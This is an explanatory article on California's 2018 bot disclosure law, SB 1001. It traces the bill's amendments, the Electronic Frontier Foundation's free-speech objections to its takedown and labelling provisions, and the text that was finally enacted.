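# The Electronic Frontier Foundation and California's 2018 bot disclosure law (SB 1001)

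## California's 2018 bot bill and the free-speech rules it met

SB 1001, the Bolstering Online Transparency Act or BOT Act, is a California law on bots, which are online accounts run by software instead of a person. The governor signed it on 28 September 2018, and it took effect on 1 July 2019. The law forbids anyone to hide from a Californian that an account is a bot in order to deceive that person about a message and so make a sale or influence a vote. State senator Robert Hertzberg's original version, from March 2018, was broader. It covered any misleading use of an unlabelled bot and gave the largest websites 72 hours to deal with each bot that a user reported. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) opposed the bill on free-speech grounds, the Legislature narrowed it over the summer, and EFF then praised the result.

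EFF is a San Francisco non-profit that campaigns for civil liberties in digital technology. In a May 2018 letter to Hertzberg, EFF (2018) said it had more than 40,000 active donors and members.

### Bots in 2018 and the case against them

A bot is any software that runs automated tasks on a network. Senate staff analyses, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1001* (2018), give as examples the crawlers that find pages for search engines, the YouTube system that spots copyrighted video, and the chatbot that books a flight. Hertzberg was targeting a narrower class, the social bot. *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (Varol, Ferrara and colleagues, 2017) defines social bots as accounts controlled by software that generates content and interacts with other accounts. Many did useful work, such as spreading news or coordinating volunteers. Others faked grassroots political support or passed on rumours. Their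 conversation was rudimentary, but one operator with enough of them could create the appearance of a mass movement.

Most of the argument was about Twitter, which allowed bots and encouraged developers to build good ones. Hertzberg's office ran its own bot, @Bot_Hertzberg, and identified it as one in its profile.

Hertzberg called the problem fraud. He told Eaves (2018), in *The California lawmaker who wants to call a bot a bot*, that the law had always had to catch up with new ways of cheating. When people began paying by check, he said, legislators wrote laws against phony checks, and he saw a machine that passes for a human as the same kind of problem. He said he did not want to control what bots said, as long as readers knew a computer was behind them.

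His most prominent example was the 2016 presidential election. Twitter (2018) had just told Congress that it had found 50,258 automated accounts with links to Russia that posted about the election, about 0.016 percent of all accounts on the service. It separately counted 3,841 accounts connected to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda organisation. The two counts are easy to confuse, but they involve different problems, because people can run a fake account by hand. Eaves cites an earlier figure of 2,752 Russian accounts, fewer than half of them bots, so a label for bots would not cover most of them.

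Some of the larger figures in circulation were based on how often an account posted. In *SB 1001 (Hertzberg)* (2018), staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted an Oxford University finding that "highly automated" accounts produced close to 18 percent of Twitter traffic about the election. The Oxford researchers counted an account as highly automated if it posted about the election at least 450 times during the study, which a very active person could also do.

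The evidence for Hertzberg's commercial example was stronger. *The Follower Factory* (Confessore, Dance and colleagues, 2018), a New York Times investigation published in January 2018, described an American company, Devumi, that sold Twitter followers to celebrities, businesses and others who wanted to look popular. Devumi had supplied more than 200 million followers from a stock of at least 3.5 million automated accounts, selling each many times. At least 55,000 of the accounts used the names, pictures or other personal details of real people, some of them minors. One copied a Minnesota teenager and promoted pornography under her name.

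A federal case against Devumi bears on whether California needed a new law. In 2019 Devumi and its owner settled the first case over the sale of fake followers brought by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The FTC relied on its existing power over deceptive business practices. The settlement banned them from making such sales and included a $2.5 million judgment, of which the agency agreed to suspend all but $250,000.

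When Hertzberg announced the bill, his office cited an estimate that as many as 15 percent of Twitter accounts were bots, according to Capital Public Radio's *California lawmaker hopes bot bill sheds light on fake social media accounts* (2018). That figure, which nearly everyone repeated, is the top of a range of 9 to 15 percent that Varol and colleagues had published the year before. They scored about 14 million active accounts that posted in English, using a program trained on known bots and known humans. The program used 1,150 features of each account, including its followers, the timing of its posts and its vocabulary.

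The study was careful, but bots were hard to identify. When volunteers judged a sample of 3,000 accounts by eye, any two of them agreed only 75 percent of the time. The program matched the human labels for about 86 percent of accounts once the researchers weighted the result to the whole population. Its error rate was therefore about as large as the share of bots they were trying to measure, though false positives and false negatives partly cancel out. The suspected bots also included accounts that only posted material from connected applications, which need not deceive anyone.

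People who later cited the number left out these cautions. Judiciary Committee staff wrote that up to 15 percent of Twitter accounts were "fake", which they calculated as 48 million users. GovTech's *Senators Consider Bot Legislation* reported that a lobbyist for the bill's sponsor spoke of 48 million "unlabeled" bots at a hearing in April. Twitter maintained that the true number was far lower.

Later research has not settled how many Twitter accounts are bots. *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022), a survey of earlier studies, found estimates of roughly 9 to 21 percent for spam or bot accounts. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022) criticized the public detection tool that grew out of the Indiana research, noting that in January 2021 it had classed the verified accounts of Reuters and Bernie Sanders as bots.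 Hertzberg's 15 percent was an accurate reading of the top of one study's range, but it was close to useless as a measure of how many accounts were misleading people.

### From wine returns to the March text

When Hertzberg introduced SB 1001 on 5 February 2018, it would have made small, non-substantive changes to the rules under which a shop may return wine to its supplier. He evidently had bots in mind already, since Capital Public Radio reported the same day that a bot bill was due that week. The wine text looks like a placeholder, which legislators in Sacramento commonly use to hold a bill number until the real language is ready. On 14 March Hertzberg replaced it with five new sections for the state's Business and Professions Code.

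The first section defined a bot as any machine, device or software "designed to mimic or behave like a natural person" so well that a reasonable person could not tell it was artificial. (In law, a "natural person" is a human being, as opposed to a company.) It defined "online" to include every public-facing website or application. It defined "online platform" much more narrowly, as a site or application with at least 50 million monthly visitors or users in the United States for most of the preceding year.

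The bill would make it unlawful for any person, including companies and government bodies, to use a bot to communicate or interact with people in California online "with the intention of misleading" and without clearly disclosing that the bot was not a natural person. The text did not specify what the intended deception had to be about or limit the ban to advertising or politics.

The 50-million-user threshold applied only to the duties of platforms. The person behind a bot had to disclose it on a website of any size. The sponsor's announcement, Common Sense Media's *Common Sense Supports BOT Act to Identify Bot Accounts on Social Media* (2018), blurred this distinction by saying that bots would need labels if they appeared on a site with more than 50 million users.

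A disclosure had to be clear and conspicuous to every human being with whom the bot dealt. The words "is a bot" or "auto-generated" would do. The bill went into some detail on presentation:

- in text, larger or contrasting type, or marks that set the statement apart;
- in audio, a clearly audible statement at the start;
- in video, a written notice on screen for at least four seconds, together with a spoken one.

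The bill also required platforms to give users a way to report bots they suspected of breaking the rule. After receiving a report, a platform had to investigate "expeditiously" and decide whether to label the account as a bot or remove it. An investigation and response within 72 hours of the notice counted as expeditious. The wording left open whether a slower response could also qualify, but Assembly staff later treated 72 hours as a de facto limit. The bill gave the holder of a reported account no chance to reply. Platforms also had to send the state's Attorney General bimonthly reports on the notices they received and how they responded.

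The bill's new duties applied in addition to those under other laws, and if a court struck down one part, the others would survive. The bill set no penalty of its own. In describing existing law, the California Senate Judiciary Committee cited the state's unfair competition statute, which lets the Attorney General, local prosecutors and people who have lost money ask a court to stop an unlawful business practice.

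### Who wanted it and who did not

The idea came from Common Sense Kids Action, the lobbying arm of Common Sense Media, a non-profit that advises families on children's use of media. Committee papers name it as the bill's sponsor, which in California means the outside group that brings a proposal to a legislator. It was concerned that teenagers got much of their news from social media and could not tell which accounts were real. Shum Preston, a member of its staff, told Capital Public Radio of another worry, that a company might pay for artificial intelligence that simulated friendship with a child to sell the child something.

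The first committee hearing, on 16 April, drew opposition from five business groups: the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computing Technology Industry Association (CompTIA), the wireless industry association CTIA, the Data and Marketing Association, and the Internet Association. By the second hearing, on 24 April, the California Grocers Association, the Internet Coalition and TechNet had joined them. EFF was on neither list, but it appears among the opponents in late May.

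The industry groups objected on practical grounds. They wrote that parts of the bill were vague, that it placed "onerous burdens" on website operators, and that it could slow their sites down "while failing to stop bad actors". At the first hearing, Senator Josh Newman, a Democrat, told Hertzberg that the bill seemed to shift responsibility from the user to the business, but he voted for it. Representatives of TechNet and the Internet Association told the senators that they were working with Hertzberg on wording they could support.

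Steven Greenhut of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wanted the Legislature to stay out of the issue entirely. In a newspaper column quoted in Capitol Weekly's *Hot on the trail of the 'bots'*, he called it naïve to think lawmakers could fix "with a few paragraphs" what the industry was struggling to control. The bill passed the two committees 8–1 and 5–1.

### Free-speech law and the DMCA

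EFF objected to the bill on constitutional grounds. The First Amendment forbids Congress from abridging the freedom of speech, and courts apply the same rule to the states. The amendment restrains only government, so a social network that deletes an account on its own initiative does not violate it, but a law that makes the network delete the account may.

How courts treat a law that affects speech depends first on whether it is content-based, meaning that it singles out a subject or viewpoint. A June analysis by Assembly staff, in the CalMatters collection, illustrated the distinction with two examples. A ban on posting any sign on a utility pole is content-neutral because it applies whatever the sign says. A ban on picketing that exempts labour disputes is content-based because an official has to read the placard to know whether the picket is legal.

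Courts presume that a content-based law is invalid and ordinarily apply **strict scrutiny**, which requires the government to show that the law is the least restrictive way of serving a compelling interest. A content-neutral law faces **intermediate scrutiny**, which is easier to survive. The law must serve a significant interest, be narrowly tailored to it, and leave people ample other ways to communicate. Political argument and art also get the most protection, commercial speech gets less, and obscenity and incitement get even less.

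**Narrow tailoring** means that a law closely fits the problem it addresses. A city can reduce litter by fining people who drop leaflets in the street. Banning leaflets would also reduce litter, but it would silence everyone who wants to hand them out. Intermediate scrutiny allows a law to be somewhat broader than necessary, as long as it does not burden substantially more speech than its purpose requires, while strict scrutiny does not allow this extra breadth.

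The right to speak includes a right not to speak. When the government makes people say something they would have left out, lawyers call it **compelled speech**, and courts examine the law closely. The usual authority is *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), in which the Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina rule that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors how much of the money went to charity. The Court reasoned that adding compulsory words to a message changes the message, even though the facts they state may be true and useful.

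The First Amendment protects **anonymous speech** for a similar reason, since speakers may leave out their names just as they may leave out other content. In *Talley v. California* (1960), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous handbills, noting that persecuted groups had often been able to criticise their rulers only anonymously. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), it extended the principle to campaign leaflets, reasoning that the First Amendment protects an author's choice to remain anonymous whether the author fears retaliation or social ostracism or simply wants privacy.

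EFF would compare the 72-hour clause to a copyright statute, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA). The DMCA protects websites from paying damages when their users upload infringing material, provided the sites follow a notice-and-takedown process. A copyright owner sends the site a notice that identifies the work and the allegedly infringing copy, and states a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised. To stay protected, the site must remove the material promptly, without a court first reviewing the claim. The site then tells the user, who may send a counter-notice. Unless the copyright owner goes to court, the site must restore the material 10 to 14 business days after receiving the counter-notice.

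The statute makes people who knowingly send false notices liable for damages, but sites still have an incentive to remove videos. A site must decide without knowing whether a video is lawful. It loses very little by removing a lawful video, but may lose its legal protection if it leaves up an unlawful one.

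## What EFF objected to in the bill, April to June 2018

EFF expected SB 1001 to push social networks towards removal in the same way. EFF's *S.B. 1001 (Hertzberg)* (2018), a letter to Senator Jerry Hill dated 12 April, mostly makes this argument. Hill's committee held the first hearing four days later, and the letter may have arrived too late for EFF to appear on the staff's list of opponents. EFF's second letter, *SB 1001 (B.O.T. Act of 2018)* (2018), written to Hertzberg on 21 May, deals mainly with constitutional law. A blog post later that month made the same points to the public.

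### False reports and the 72-hour limit

EFF began with how platforms handled complaints under their own rules. It wrote that people who want to silence someone learn which features of a post trigger a removal, then report lawful posts that have those features. It named Muslim civil rights leaders, democracy activists in Vietnam and Black Lives Matter activists among the targets. EFF argued that a legal duty to remove posts made the problem worse, because companies that fear a penalty comply with even absurd requests. It had seen abusive copyright notices from a would-be Senate candidate, small businesses and the president of Ecuador.

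SB 1001 would add a deadline for platforms to respond to reports of bots. After a report, a platform could pay someone to investigate, or it could label or delete the account without investigating. EFF concluded that platforms would choose the second option and remove lawful speakers along with the bots. It also saw a problem in the March definition of a bot, and asked how a platform could tell that an account was artificial if a reasonable person could not.

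Platforms can see information that readers can't, such as an account's network address, mouse movements and keystroke timing, but EFF argued in May that each can mislead. Virtual private networks (VPNs) and Tor, which relays traffic through several computers, hide a user's real address, so an ordinary person who values privacy can look suspicious. Someone who dictates by speech-to-text may produce whole paragraphs without touching a key. Platforms could also set a Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a human from a computer, but this does not work against what EFF called a "centaur", an account run by a human and a machine together. EFF also thought bots were getting good at passing such tests.

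EFF had good reason to doubt the accuracy of bot detection. Even if a platform identified bots somewhat more accurately than in the study behind Hertzberg's 15 percent figure, it would still mislabel many people.

The comparison with copyright law is weaker on incentives, because SB 1001 had no equivalent of the DMCA's threat of damages. It required a platform to determine "whether or not" to label or remove an account. A company that took a quick look and left the account alone would apparently have complied too, so leaving an account up could take as little effort as deleting it. But the bill had weaker safeguards than the DMCA, with no counter-notice and no penalty for false reports, and a user only had to suspect that an account was a bot to report it. EFF's examples show that people abuse reporting systems, but not how often the abuse succeeds.

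Supporters of the bill replied that platforms could label accounts instead of removing them. EFF answered that the label was meant to make readers treat an account differently. If it worked, readers would discount a human who was labelled by mistake, and being labelled "so that nobody listens to you" could do as much harm as a ban. The point about readers is hard to dispute, because a label that didn't affect them would be pointless. The comparison with a ban goes too far. A mislabelled person can still post, keep followers and tell them about the mistake, none of which a deleted user can do on that service. EFF also had no evidence of how heavily readers discount a labelled account.

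Some people who shared EFF's concern for free speech wanted platforms to have duties. The Legislature later dropped the 72-hour clause, which John Frank Weaver (2018), a lawyer who believes that the First Amendment protects the speech of machines as well as people, called a mistake in *Everything Is Not Terminator*. He argued that platforms were best placed to deal with bots and that the state had few resources to spare. He accepted that 72 hours was tight and that platforms would remove some real people. He proposed allowing 96 or 120 hours and suspending accounts instead of removing them, so that a human could contact the platform and correct the error. Calo and Lamo, two University of Washington scholars whose work EFF cited against the bill, suggested in a BuzzFeed News essay that government might do better to hold platforms accountable for doing too little.

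### Whether a label could unmask anyone

In May, EFF added an argument about anonymity that is closely tied to Weaver's appeal process. EFF acknowledged in a post that October that a label saying "is a bot" does not reveal who runs an account, but it saw a danger in disputes over the label. If a platform labeled an anonymous person as a bot, and the person objected and was asked for proof, the easiest proof would be a name and an identity document. The person would then have to either accept the label or give up anonymity.

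Given the error rates and the scope for false reports, platforms would almost certainly have mislabelled some people as bots. It was much less certain that they would have demanded proof of identity. The bill required no identity checks or even an appeal process, so a platform could have complied by refusing to hear objections at all, which would have been unfair but would not have unmasked anyone. EFF itself wrote in October that platforms "might have required" verification. By contrast, AB 1950, another California bill that year, would have explicitly required social networks to label automated accounts and link each one to a natural person, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

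The cost of examining documents would also have discouraged identity checks. Techdirt's *California's War On 'Bots' Could Be A Steep Uphill Climb* reports that Twitter was challenging more than 9.9 million potentially spammy or automated accounts every week in May 2018, and checking documents on that scale would have been very expensive. A platform might have demanded them only in cases it could not easily resolve another way, but those cases could include the dissidents EFF was worried about.

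Enforcing the law could also cost people their anonymity, whatever platforms chose to do. In *Regulating Bot Speech*, Lamo and Calo (2019) imagine an anonymous Twitter account that keeps criticising a local politician who is running for re-election. The politician decides the account is a bot and complains to a prosecutor, who has to find out who is behind it to bring a case. Twitter must identify the operator if the account is a bot, and if a person writes it, that person has to come forward to say so. No official procedure let people prove they were human without revealing their identity, so Lamo and Calo assumed that virtually every enforcement action would unmask someone. Such a law "creates a tool to unmask people just by calling them bots", Calo said in a news article excerpted in Stanford CIS's *Is that tweet from a human?*

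This argument was stronger than the one about platform appeals, because the law would achieve little without enforcement, which requires a defendant. But an accusation would not usually be enough to unmask a speaker. Lamo and Calo themselves describe the test that many American courts apply before they unmask an anonymous online speaker in a defamation case. The plaintiff must try to notify the speaker, identify the statements at issue and produce evidence for every element of the claim. The court then weighs the harm to each side. A court might well require something similar in a bot case, although speakers have had less protection from grand jury subpoenas.

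Lamo and Calo also thought that in 2019 a person accused of being a bot could usually disprove it by holding a conversation, since bots could not yet do so convincingly. They expected bots to gain that ability, and bots now have it. They suggested that platforms or a trusted third party could certify an account as human without using a real name. Prosecutors would not have had to accept such a certificate unless the law required it. Lamo and Calo also suggested that legislators could penalise people who filed false reports to silence someone.

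Weaver thought the concern was irrelevant to commercial and political speech. He wrote that programmers could use anonymous personal accounts, which the bill did not cover, to post anything they wanted a bot to say. That answers the worry about people who run bots, but it does not help a human whose anonymous account is mistaken for a bot. Weaver did not explain how a suspended user would prove the mistake to a platform.

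Jeremy Gillula of EFF made a broader claim to Techdirt after the governor signed the law. He said that to tell whether an account was a bot, a government would have to know where, when and how every post was made, and that this would "destroy any possibility of anonymous speech online". SB 1001 did not give California that access. Gillula was describing what the state would need to enforce the law reliably, which is a good reason to expect little enforcement but not evidence that the bill would have ended anonymity.

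### Poets, satirists and researchers

EFF objected that the bill was too broad because a bot often carries a person's own words, processed through a program. The First Amendment protects those words, and federal appeals courts have held that it also protects computer code. A law covering every kind of bot would therefore restrict protected speech along with fraud. EFF cited @soft_focuses, a Twitter account that posted poetry without saying it was a bot, CensusAmericans, a bot from the news site FiveThirtyEight, and a bot that drew people into arguing with it for hours.

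A label would have affected some of these bots more than others. FiveThirtyEight had introduced CensusAmericans to its readers as a bot, so a label would have changed little. But it would have spoiled the arguing bot, which was funny only while its victims thought they were arguing with a person.

Lamo and Calo found a more serious case in academic research. Kevin Munger, a political scientist, created Twitter bots that posed as men, some black and some white, with different numbers of followers. When a user harassed someone with a racist slur, a bot replied that such language hurts real people. Users cut back on the slur most when the bot appeared to be a white man with many followers. Munger was measuring how people respond to a speaker's apparent identity, so a notice that the speaker was a machine would have spoiled the experiment.

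The premise that bots carry human speech is less obvious when programmers cannot predict what the bots will say. Microsoft's Twitter bot Tay, for example, picked up abuse from other users within hours and posted hateful messages that Microsoft had not written. Lamo and Calo thought the First Amendment still applied, partly because it protects readers and listeners as well as speakers. They added that this only requires courts to examine a law on bots and does not make bots immune from regulation.

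EFF was right to write in May that the bill targeted all social bots. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis called the bill "fairly narrow" because it applied only to people who used bots with the intention of misleading. But the analysis also set out an amendment, which Hertzberg had agreed to take, under which the law would presume that intent unless the person disclosed the bot. With that presumption, the limit on intent had almost no effect. Gillula therefore had a point when he told Techdirt that the bill would have outlawed the chatbot Olivia Taters simply for lacking a label.

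### Compelled speech and the easier test

EFF also objected that the label was compelled speech, and thought this was worst when the added words interfered with the speaker's message. The words "is a bot" would defeat the purpose of an artist who wants the audience to wonder whether a human is writing.

EFF argued that the bill would fail even intermediate scrutiny, the easier of the two main tests for a law to pass, so it did not try to settle which test a court would use. It accepted that preventing the manipulation of consumers and voters might be a significant government interest. But it said the bill was not narrowly tailored to that interest, because worries about manipulated voters do not justify making artists reveal whether a person or a bot produced their latest work. EFF also said the bill did not leave artists ample other ways to communicate, because work that depends on the audience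 being unsure whether a bot made it cannot be done from a labelled account.

Both points came from an early draft of Lamo and Calo's article, which they had presented at a Stanford conference in April. In the published version, Lamo and Calo thank EFF for engaging with their work. EFF's agreement with the article is therefore not independent confirmation of either point.

The tailoring argument is strong, and even Weaver thought the original bill would probably have failed in court because it did not distinguish between kinds of bots. The argument about other ways to communicate applies much less widely. Lamo and Calo accept that advertisers have plenty of alternatives, and someone with a political opinion can simply post it. A court might have exempted artists and upheld the rest of the law.

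People usually defend compelled labels by pointing out that governments often require them. Manufacturers must put their names on products, people paid to endorse something on social media must say so, and campaign advertisements must identify their sponsors. The Supreme Court has upheld commercial disclosure requirements that are reasonably related to preventing deception. Hertzberg saw SB 1001 the same way. "You can say whatever the heck you want," he said, in a remark quoted by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Do social media bots have a right to free speech?*, adding that anonymous marketing and electioneering bots were committing fraud. This argument supports labeling bots that sell or campaign, but it doesn't justify requiring a label on a poem, as the bill also did in the spring of 2018.

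Weaver argued that a version limited to sales and elections would be constitutional. Such a law would no longer be content-neutral, so he expected courts to use a stricter test for political speech and ask whether it was narrowly tailored to an overriding state interest. He thought the law would meet that test because the 2016 election had shown the state's interest in keeping bad actors from using bots to influence votes, and the Supreme Court had upheld disclosure rules for election advertising because they do not stop anyone from speaking. But Weaver did not address compelled speech as a separate objection, so he answered only part of EFF's letter.

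Lamo and Calo largely agreed with Weaver on this. They preferred separate rules for particular kinds of bots, each justified by a particular harm, and suggested that legislatures first try existing law and then perhaps start with commercial bots. They agreed that such a law would have to survive review as compelled speech, because it would no longer qualify as a neutral rule about the manner of speaking. They were less confident than Weaver about elections, where the line between campaigning and ordinary political opinion is hard to draw. In 2018, the Supreme Court struck down Minnesota's ban on "political" clothing at polling places, partly because it was unclear what "political" covered.

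Lamo and Calo also worried that labeling every bot would let anyone search for bots and block them as a group, a concern EFF did not raise in its letters. A foreign government could use the labels required by American law to suppress bots that criticized it. Courts might not treat this as a First Amendment violation, but they thought legislators should consider it.

### From "oppose" to "oppose unless amended"

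In April, EFF asked senators to vote no and named no conditions under which it might change its position. Its letter of 21 May still included the word "Oppose", but in it EFF asked Hertzberg to withdraw the bill "until these deficiencies are addressed", which implied that he could fix it. The blog post that followed was headed "EFF Opposes Unless Amended". EFF later added a note saying it was "not opposed to bot labeling per se". It objected to the bill's scope and the takedown duty.

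EFF wrote the post in response to Google Duplex, a system that telephoned restaurants and hairdressers to make bookings. In the recordings Google released that month, Duplex said "um" and "ah" and was hard to tell from a person. After critics called this deceptive, Google said it would build in disclosure. EFF welcomed the decision and said this might be one of many cases where a label made sense, but it objected to a legal mandate that covered every case.

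EFF proposed that legislators separate good mandates from bad ones by asking why it matters that a bot is speaking rather than a human, and whether the answer justifies forcing disclosure. EFF thought that mistaking a bot for a human was not enough of a harm by itself. This was its basic disagreement with Hertzberg, who thought a machine passing for a person was already a kind of fraud.

EFF's example of a mandate that might pass was a rule for bots that urge people to vote for a candidate or ballot measure, especially when someone uses them on a large scale. It matters whether the speaker is a bot in this case because a few people can manipulate an election by using many bots to make it look as if the public agrees with them, and readers who take the bots for humans can't tell that this is happening.

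The example is persuasive about why voters might want to know, but less so about whether labels would help. Lamo and Calo point out that much of the damage comes from bots acting in large numbers. Even when labeled, bots can inflate a politician's follower count, push a topic onto a list of trends or flood a hashtag with nonsense. A reader who checks one account can learn about that account, but the total stays inflated. Lamo and Calo considered this gap between the harm and the remedy a constitutional weakness, and it would affect the targeted election rule that EFF was willing to consider as well as the broad one it opposed.

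EFF (2018) wrote to the Legislature again on 13 June, this time to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. On 21 June the Assembly limited the bill to bots used for sales or elections. The next day CapRadio's *Bot Bill Moves Ahead in California Legislature But Not Without Opposition* (2018) reported that Hertzberg said he had narrowed the bill. To represent the opponents, the station quoted EFF's April letter, which was about the bill before it was narrowed.

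## How the bill was narrowed and what the law does

Legislators amended SB 1001 four more times after March. The versions in CalMatters' collection show that the May amendments broadened part of the bill and that most of the narrowing happened on 21 June.

| Date | Main changes | Objection behind them |
|---|---|---|
| 26 April | A bot becomes an online account "either automated or designed to mimic" a human's account. The law presumes intent to mislead unless the operator discloses the bot. | Opponents thought the definition of a bot too broad, and Senate staff wanted the intent requirement clarified. |
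| 25 May | The words "either automated or" go. Disclosure now protects the operator, but silence no longer creates a presumption of intent. The 50-million-user threshold for platforms goes too. | EFF and others had attacked the breadth of the ban. No recorded objection explains the loss of the threshold. |
| 21 June | The ban covers only deception meant to bring about a sale or influence a vote. Platforms lose all their duties. "Automated" returns to the definition of a bot. | EFF objected to the scope and the takedown duty, and business groups to the burden on websites. |
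| 24 August | People must be responsible for almost none of an account's activity before it counts as a bot. A platform now needs 10 million monthly US visitors. | EFF had complained that the definition covered scheduled tweets. |

The amendments of 25 May helped artists who used unlabelled bots, because the state would have had to show that they meant to mislead people. But the amendments also removed the threshold for the 72-hour takedown duty. This hurt small websites, since the duty then applied to every public-facing website and app, including neighbourhood forums. Senate staff described the amendments as a response to opponents that clarified definitions and reporting rules, and did not mention that the duty now covered more sites.

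The May definition no longer included the word "automated" and treated any account designed to mimic a natural person's as a bot. EFF told the Assembly in June that this seemed to cover a person's scheduled tweets but to miss automated posts from a fake organisation. Its example was @Ten_GOP, a Russian-controlled account that posed as Tennessee Republicans.

In their analysis for the 19 June hearing, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection asked Hertzberg whether he thought a machine's words were inherently less trustworthy or wanted to stop people from using bots to mislead others. They warned that a bill based on the first aim would burden a great deal of protected speech, and said that a bill based on the second should name the deception it targeted. They also noted that the May text let people use a bot to fool a company, or to fool a human about anything except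 the bot's artificial identity. The staff proposed replacement wording that limited the ban to deception meant to influence a sale or a vote, and that wording is in the law today.

Staff proposed much smaller changes to the takedown duty than the Assembly adopted. They suggested a "reasonable investigation" with no fixed deadline, a chance for the accused user to respond first, and a bar on sharing platforms' records without the user's consent or a court order. These changes would have met several of EFF's objections while keeping the duty. Two days later, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018) contained no platform duty. The published analyses do not identify who asked for the deletion.

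The Senate passed the broader version of the bill 26–10 in May. The Assembly passed the narrower version 64–14 on 30 August, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 32–7 the next day. Assembly member Obernolte, who had cast the only vote against the bill in the privacy committee, voted for it on the floor.

### The enacted text

Section 17940 of the Business and Professions Code defines a bot as an automated online account where "all or substantially all of the actions ..." are not the result of a person. Its definitions of "person" and "online" are much like those in the March version of the bill.

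Section 17941 contains the ban. To win a case, a prosecutor has to prove that the defendant:

- used a bot to communicate or interact with a person in California online;
- intended to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity;
- did so in order to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the communication;
- wanted to bring about a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote in an election.

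An operator who discloses the bot is not liable under the section. The disclosure must be clear, conspicuous and "reasonably designed to inform" the people the bot interacts with. The law omits the March rules on type size and four-second video notices.

Section 17942 keeps the clauses from the March version on other laws and on partial invalidity. It also states that the chapter imposes no duty on "service providers of online platforms", including web hosts and internet providers.

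The requirement about content makes SB 1001 narrower than its usual summary, which is that bots must identify themselves when they sell or campaign. Someone who hides that an account is a bot but posts only true statements about a candidate may not have deceived anyone about the content. A prosecutor could argue that when a bot poses as a nurse to praise a hospital measure, the claim to be a nurse is part of the content. Assembly staff described deceiving people about identity as a means of deceiving them about content, which favours the narrower reading.

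Four imaginary accounts show how much the changes mattered.

| Account | March text | April text | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled poetry bot | Unlawful if it passes for human and the artist means to mislead | Unlawful unless the artist can rebut the presumption of intent | Lawful, because the poems involve no sale or vote |
| Parody account written by a human | Lawful, because no machine is involved | Probably a bot, with intent presumed | Lawful, because a person writes the posts |
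| Undisclosed campaign bot | Unlawful if it passes for human and the operator means to mislead | Unlawful unless the operator can rebut the presumption | Unlawful if the operator also means to deceive voters about the content and so influence their votes |
| One person running 100 fake accounts by hand | Lawful, because no machine is involved | Probably bots, with intent presumed | Lawful under SB 1001, because a person is behind the posts |

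Under the April text, a comedian who typed every joke in a senator's voice could have been operating a "bot", and the only safe course would have been to announce, falsely, that no natural person was involved. The same loose wording also covered the person with 100 invented identities. When legislators removed the threat to parody, they stopped covering that person too. If the person uses software to like and repost, though, whether the accounts are bots depends on how much automation amounts to "substantially all", which the law does not specify.

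The campaign bot is the hardest case to judge. Its operator would break the law by having it pose as a local voter and falsely announce that a candidate has withdrawn, if the aim was to change votes. If the bot only posts "Vote yes", there may be no false content to prosecute.

Ryan Calo, whose work with Madeline Lamo had shaped EFF's argument, described a more sympathetic case in a New York Times interview quoted in VentureBeat's *AI Weekly*. A citizen sets up a bot to criticise an official's inaction on climate change, and the official then runs for re-election. Honest criticism should be safe under the final text, because the citizen is not deceiving anyone about the content of the messages. In remarks excerpted in Stanford CIS's *A California law now means chatbots have to disclose they're not human*, Calo also worried that people who run political or commercial bots could not tell what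 the law prohibited and might hold back. The intent requirement would help such a person in court, but it would be less reassuring to a hobbyist who receives a letter from a prosecutor.

### EFF's claim of victory

In October 2018, EFF called the law "a crucial victory" and expected other states to copy it. It said it had urged the Legislature to amend the bill and "worked with Senator Hertzberg's office" to remove the dangerous parts. It praised the law's limit to sales and votes, the new definition of a bot, the removal of the takedown duty, and what it believed was a limit to large platforms.

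The best evidence for EFF's claim to have influenced the bill concerns the scope of the ban. Assembly staff quoted its letter at length in June, agreed that the bill appeared to have an overbreadth problem "as EFF has noted", and then drafted the wording that addressed it. They gave no other opponent comparable attention in their constitutional discussion. The August definition also fixed both faults EFF had pointed out in June, by excluding scheduled tweets and covering automated accounts that pose as organisations.

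The evidence on the takedown duty is weaker. EFF opposed the duty, but so did eight trade groups, some of whose members would have had to carry it out. The staff who had read EFF's letter proposed only to soften the duty. A week later, staff of the Assembly's arts and internet committee wrote that the business and technology coalition had dropped its opposition because of the June amendments. The trade groups may well have had as much influence here as EFF, or more.

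EFF's position that summer is unclear. The arts committee's staff had no opposition on file in June, yet the Senate's floor analysis of 30 August lists EFF and all eight trade groups as opponents. That list appears to be left over from May, since the analysis also includes the sponsor's praise for a bot-reporting system that the Assembly had deleted two months earlier. But O'Callaghan's *California Just Passed a Law Banning Bots From Pretending to Be Human* quotes EFF's Jeremy Gillula as telling the New York Times in July that the law would "cause a lot of collateral damage", though he may have been talking about an earlier version. EFF did not say in its October post when it had dropped its opposition.

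### The threshold that does nothing

The law's ban on deceptive bots applies to websites of any size. EFF wrongly wrote that the law "targets large platforms", meaning those with at least 10 million monthly US visitors, and concluded that it would not unduly burden small businesses or community forums. The final text uses the term "online platform" only in the term's definition and in the clause that says providers have no duty. The ban uses the word "online", which covers a deceptive sales bot on a tiny forum as well as one on Twitter.

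EFF's mistake probably comes from the August amendment. The June definition limited bots to accounts "on an online platform". In the California Legislature's redline of 24 August, legislators added the 10 million threshold to the definition of a platform and struck those four words from the definition of a bot. If they had kept the words, EFF would have been right. EFF's reassurance to small forums still holds, because the law imposes no duties on platforms of any size, but a small business that runs its own deceptive bot is not exempt.

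Others have misread the definition too. Consumers Union (2018), the advocacy arm of Consumer Reports, quoted it with the deleted words still in place. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the June 2018 definitions as existing law in *AB 410* (2025).

### Critics who wanted more

Consumers Union opposed the final bill as too weak. On 30 August, the day of the Assembly vote, it wrote to legislators asking them to delay the bill until the next session. It argued that a law about automated accounts would miss most malicious accounts, because they involve a good deal of human work, such as one person running 100 accounts as a full-time job. It wanted the bill to target artificial amplification, whether or not it was automated.

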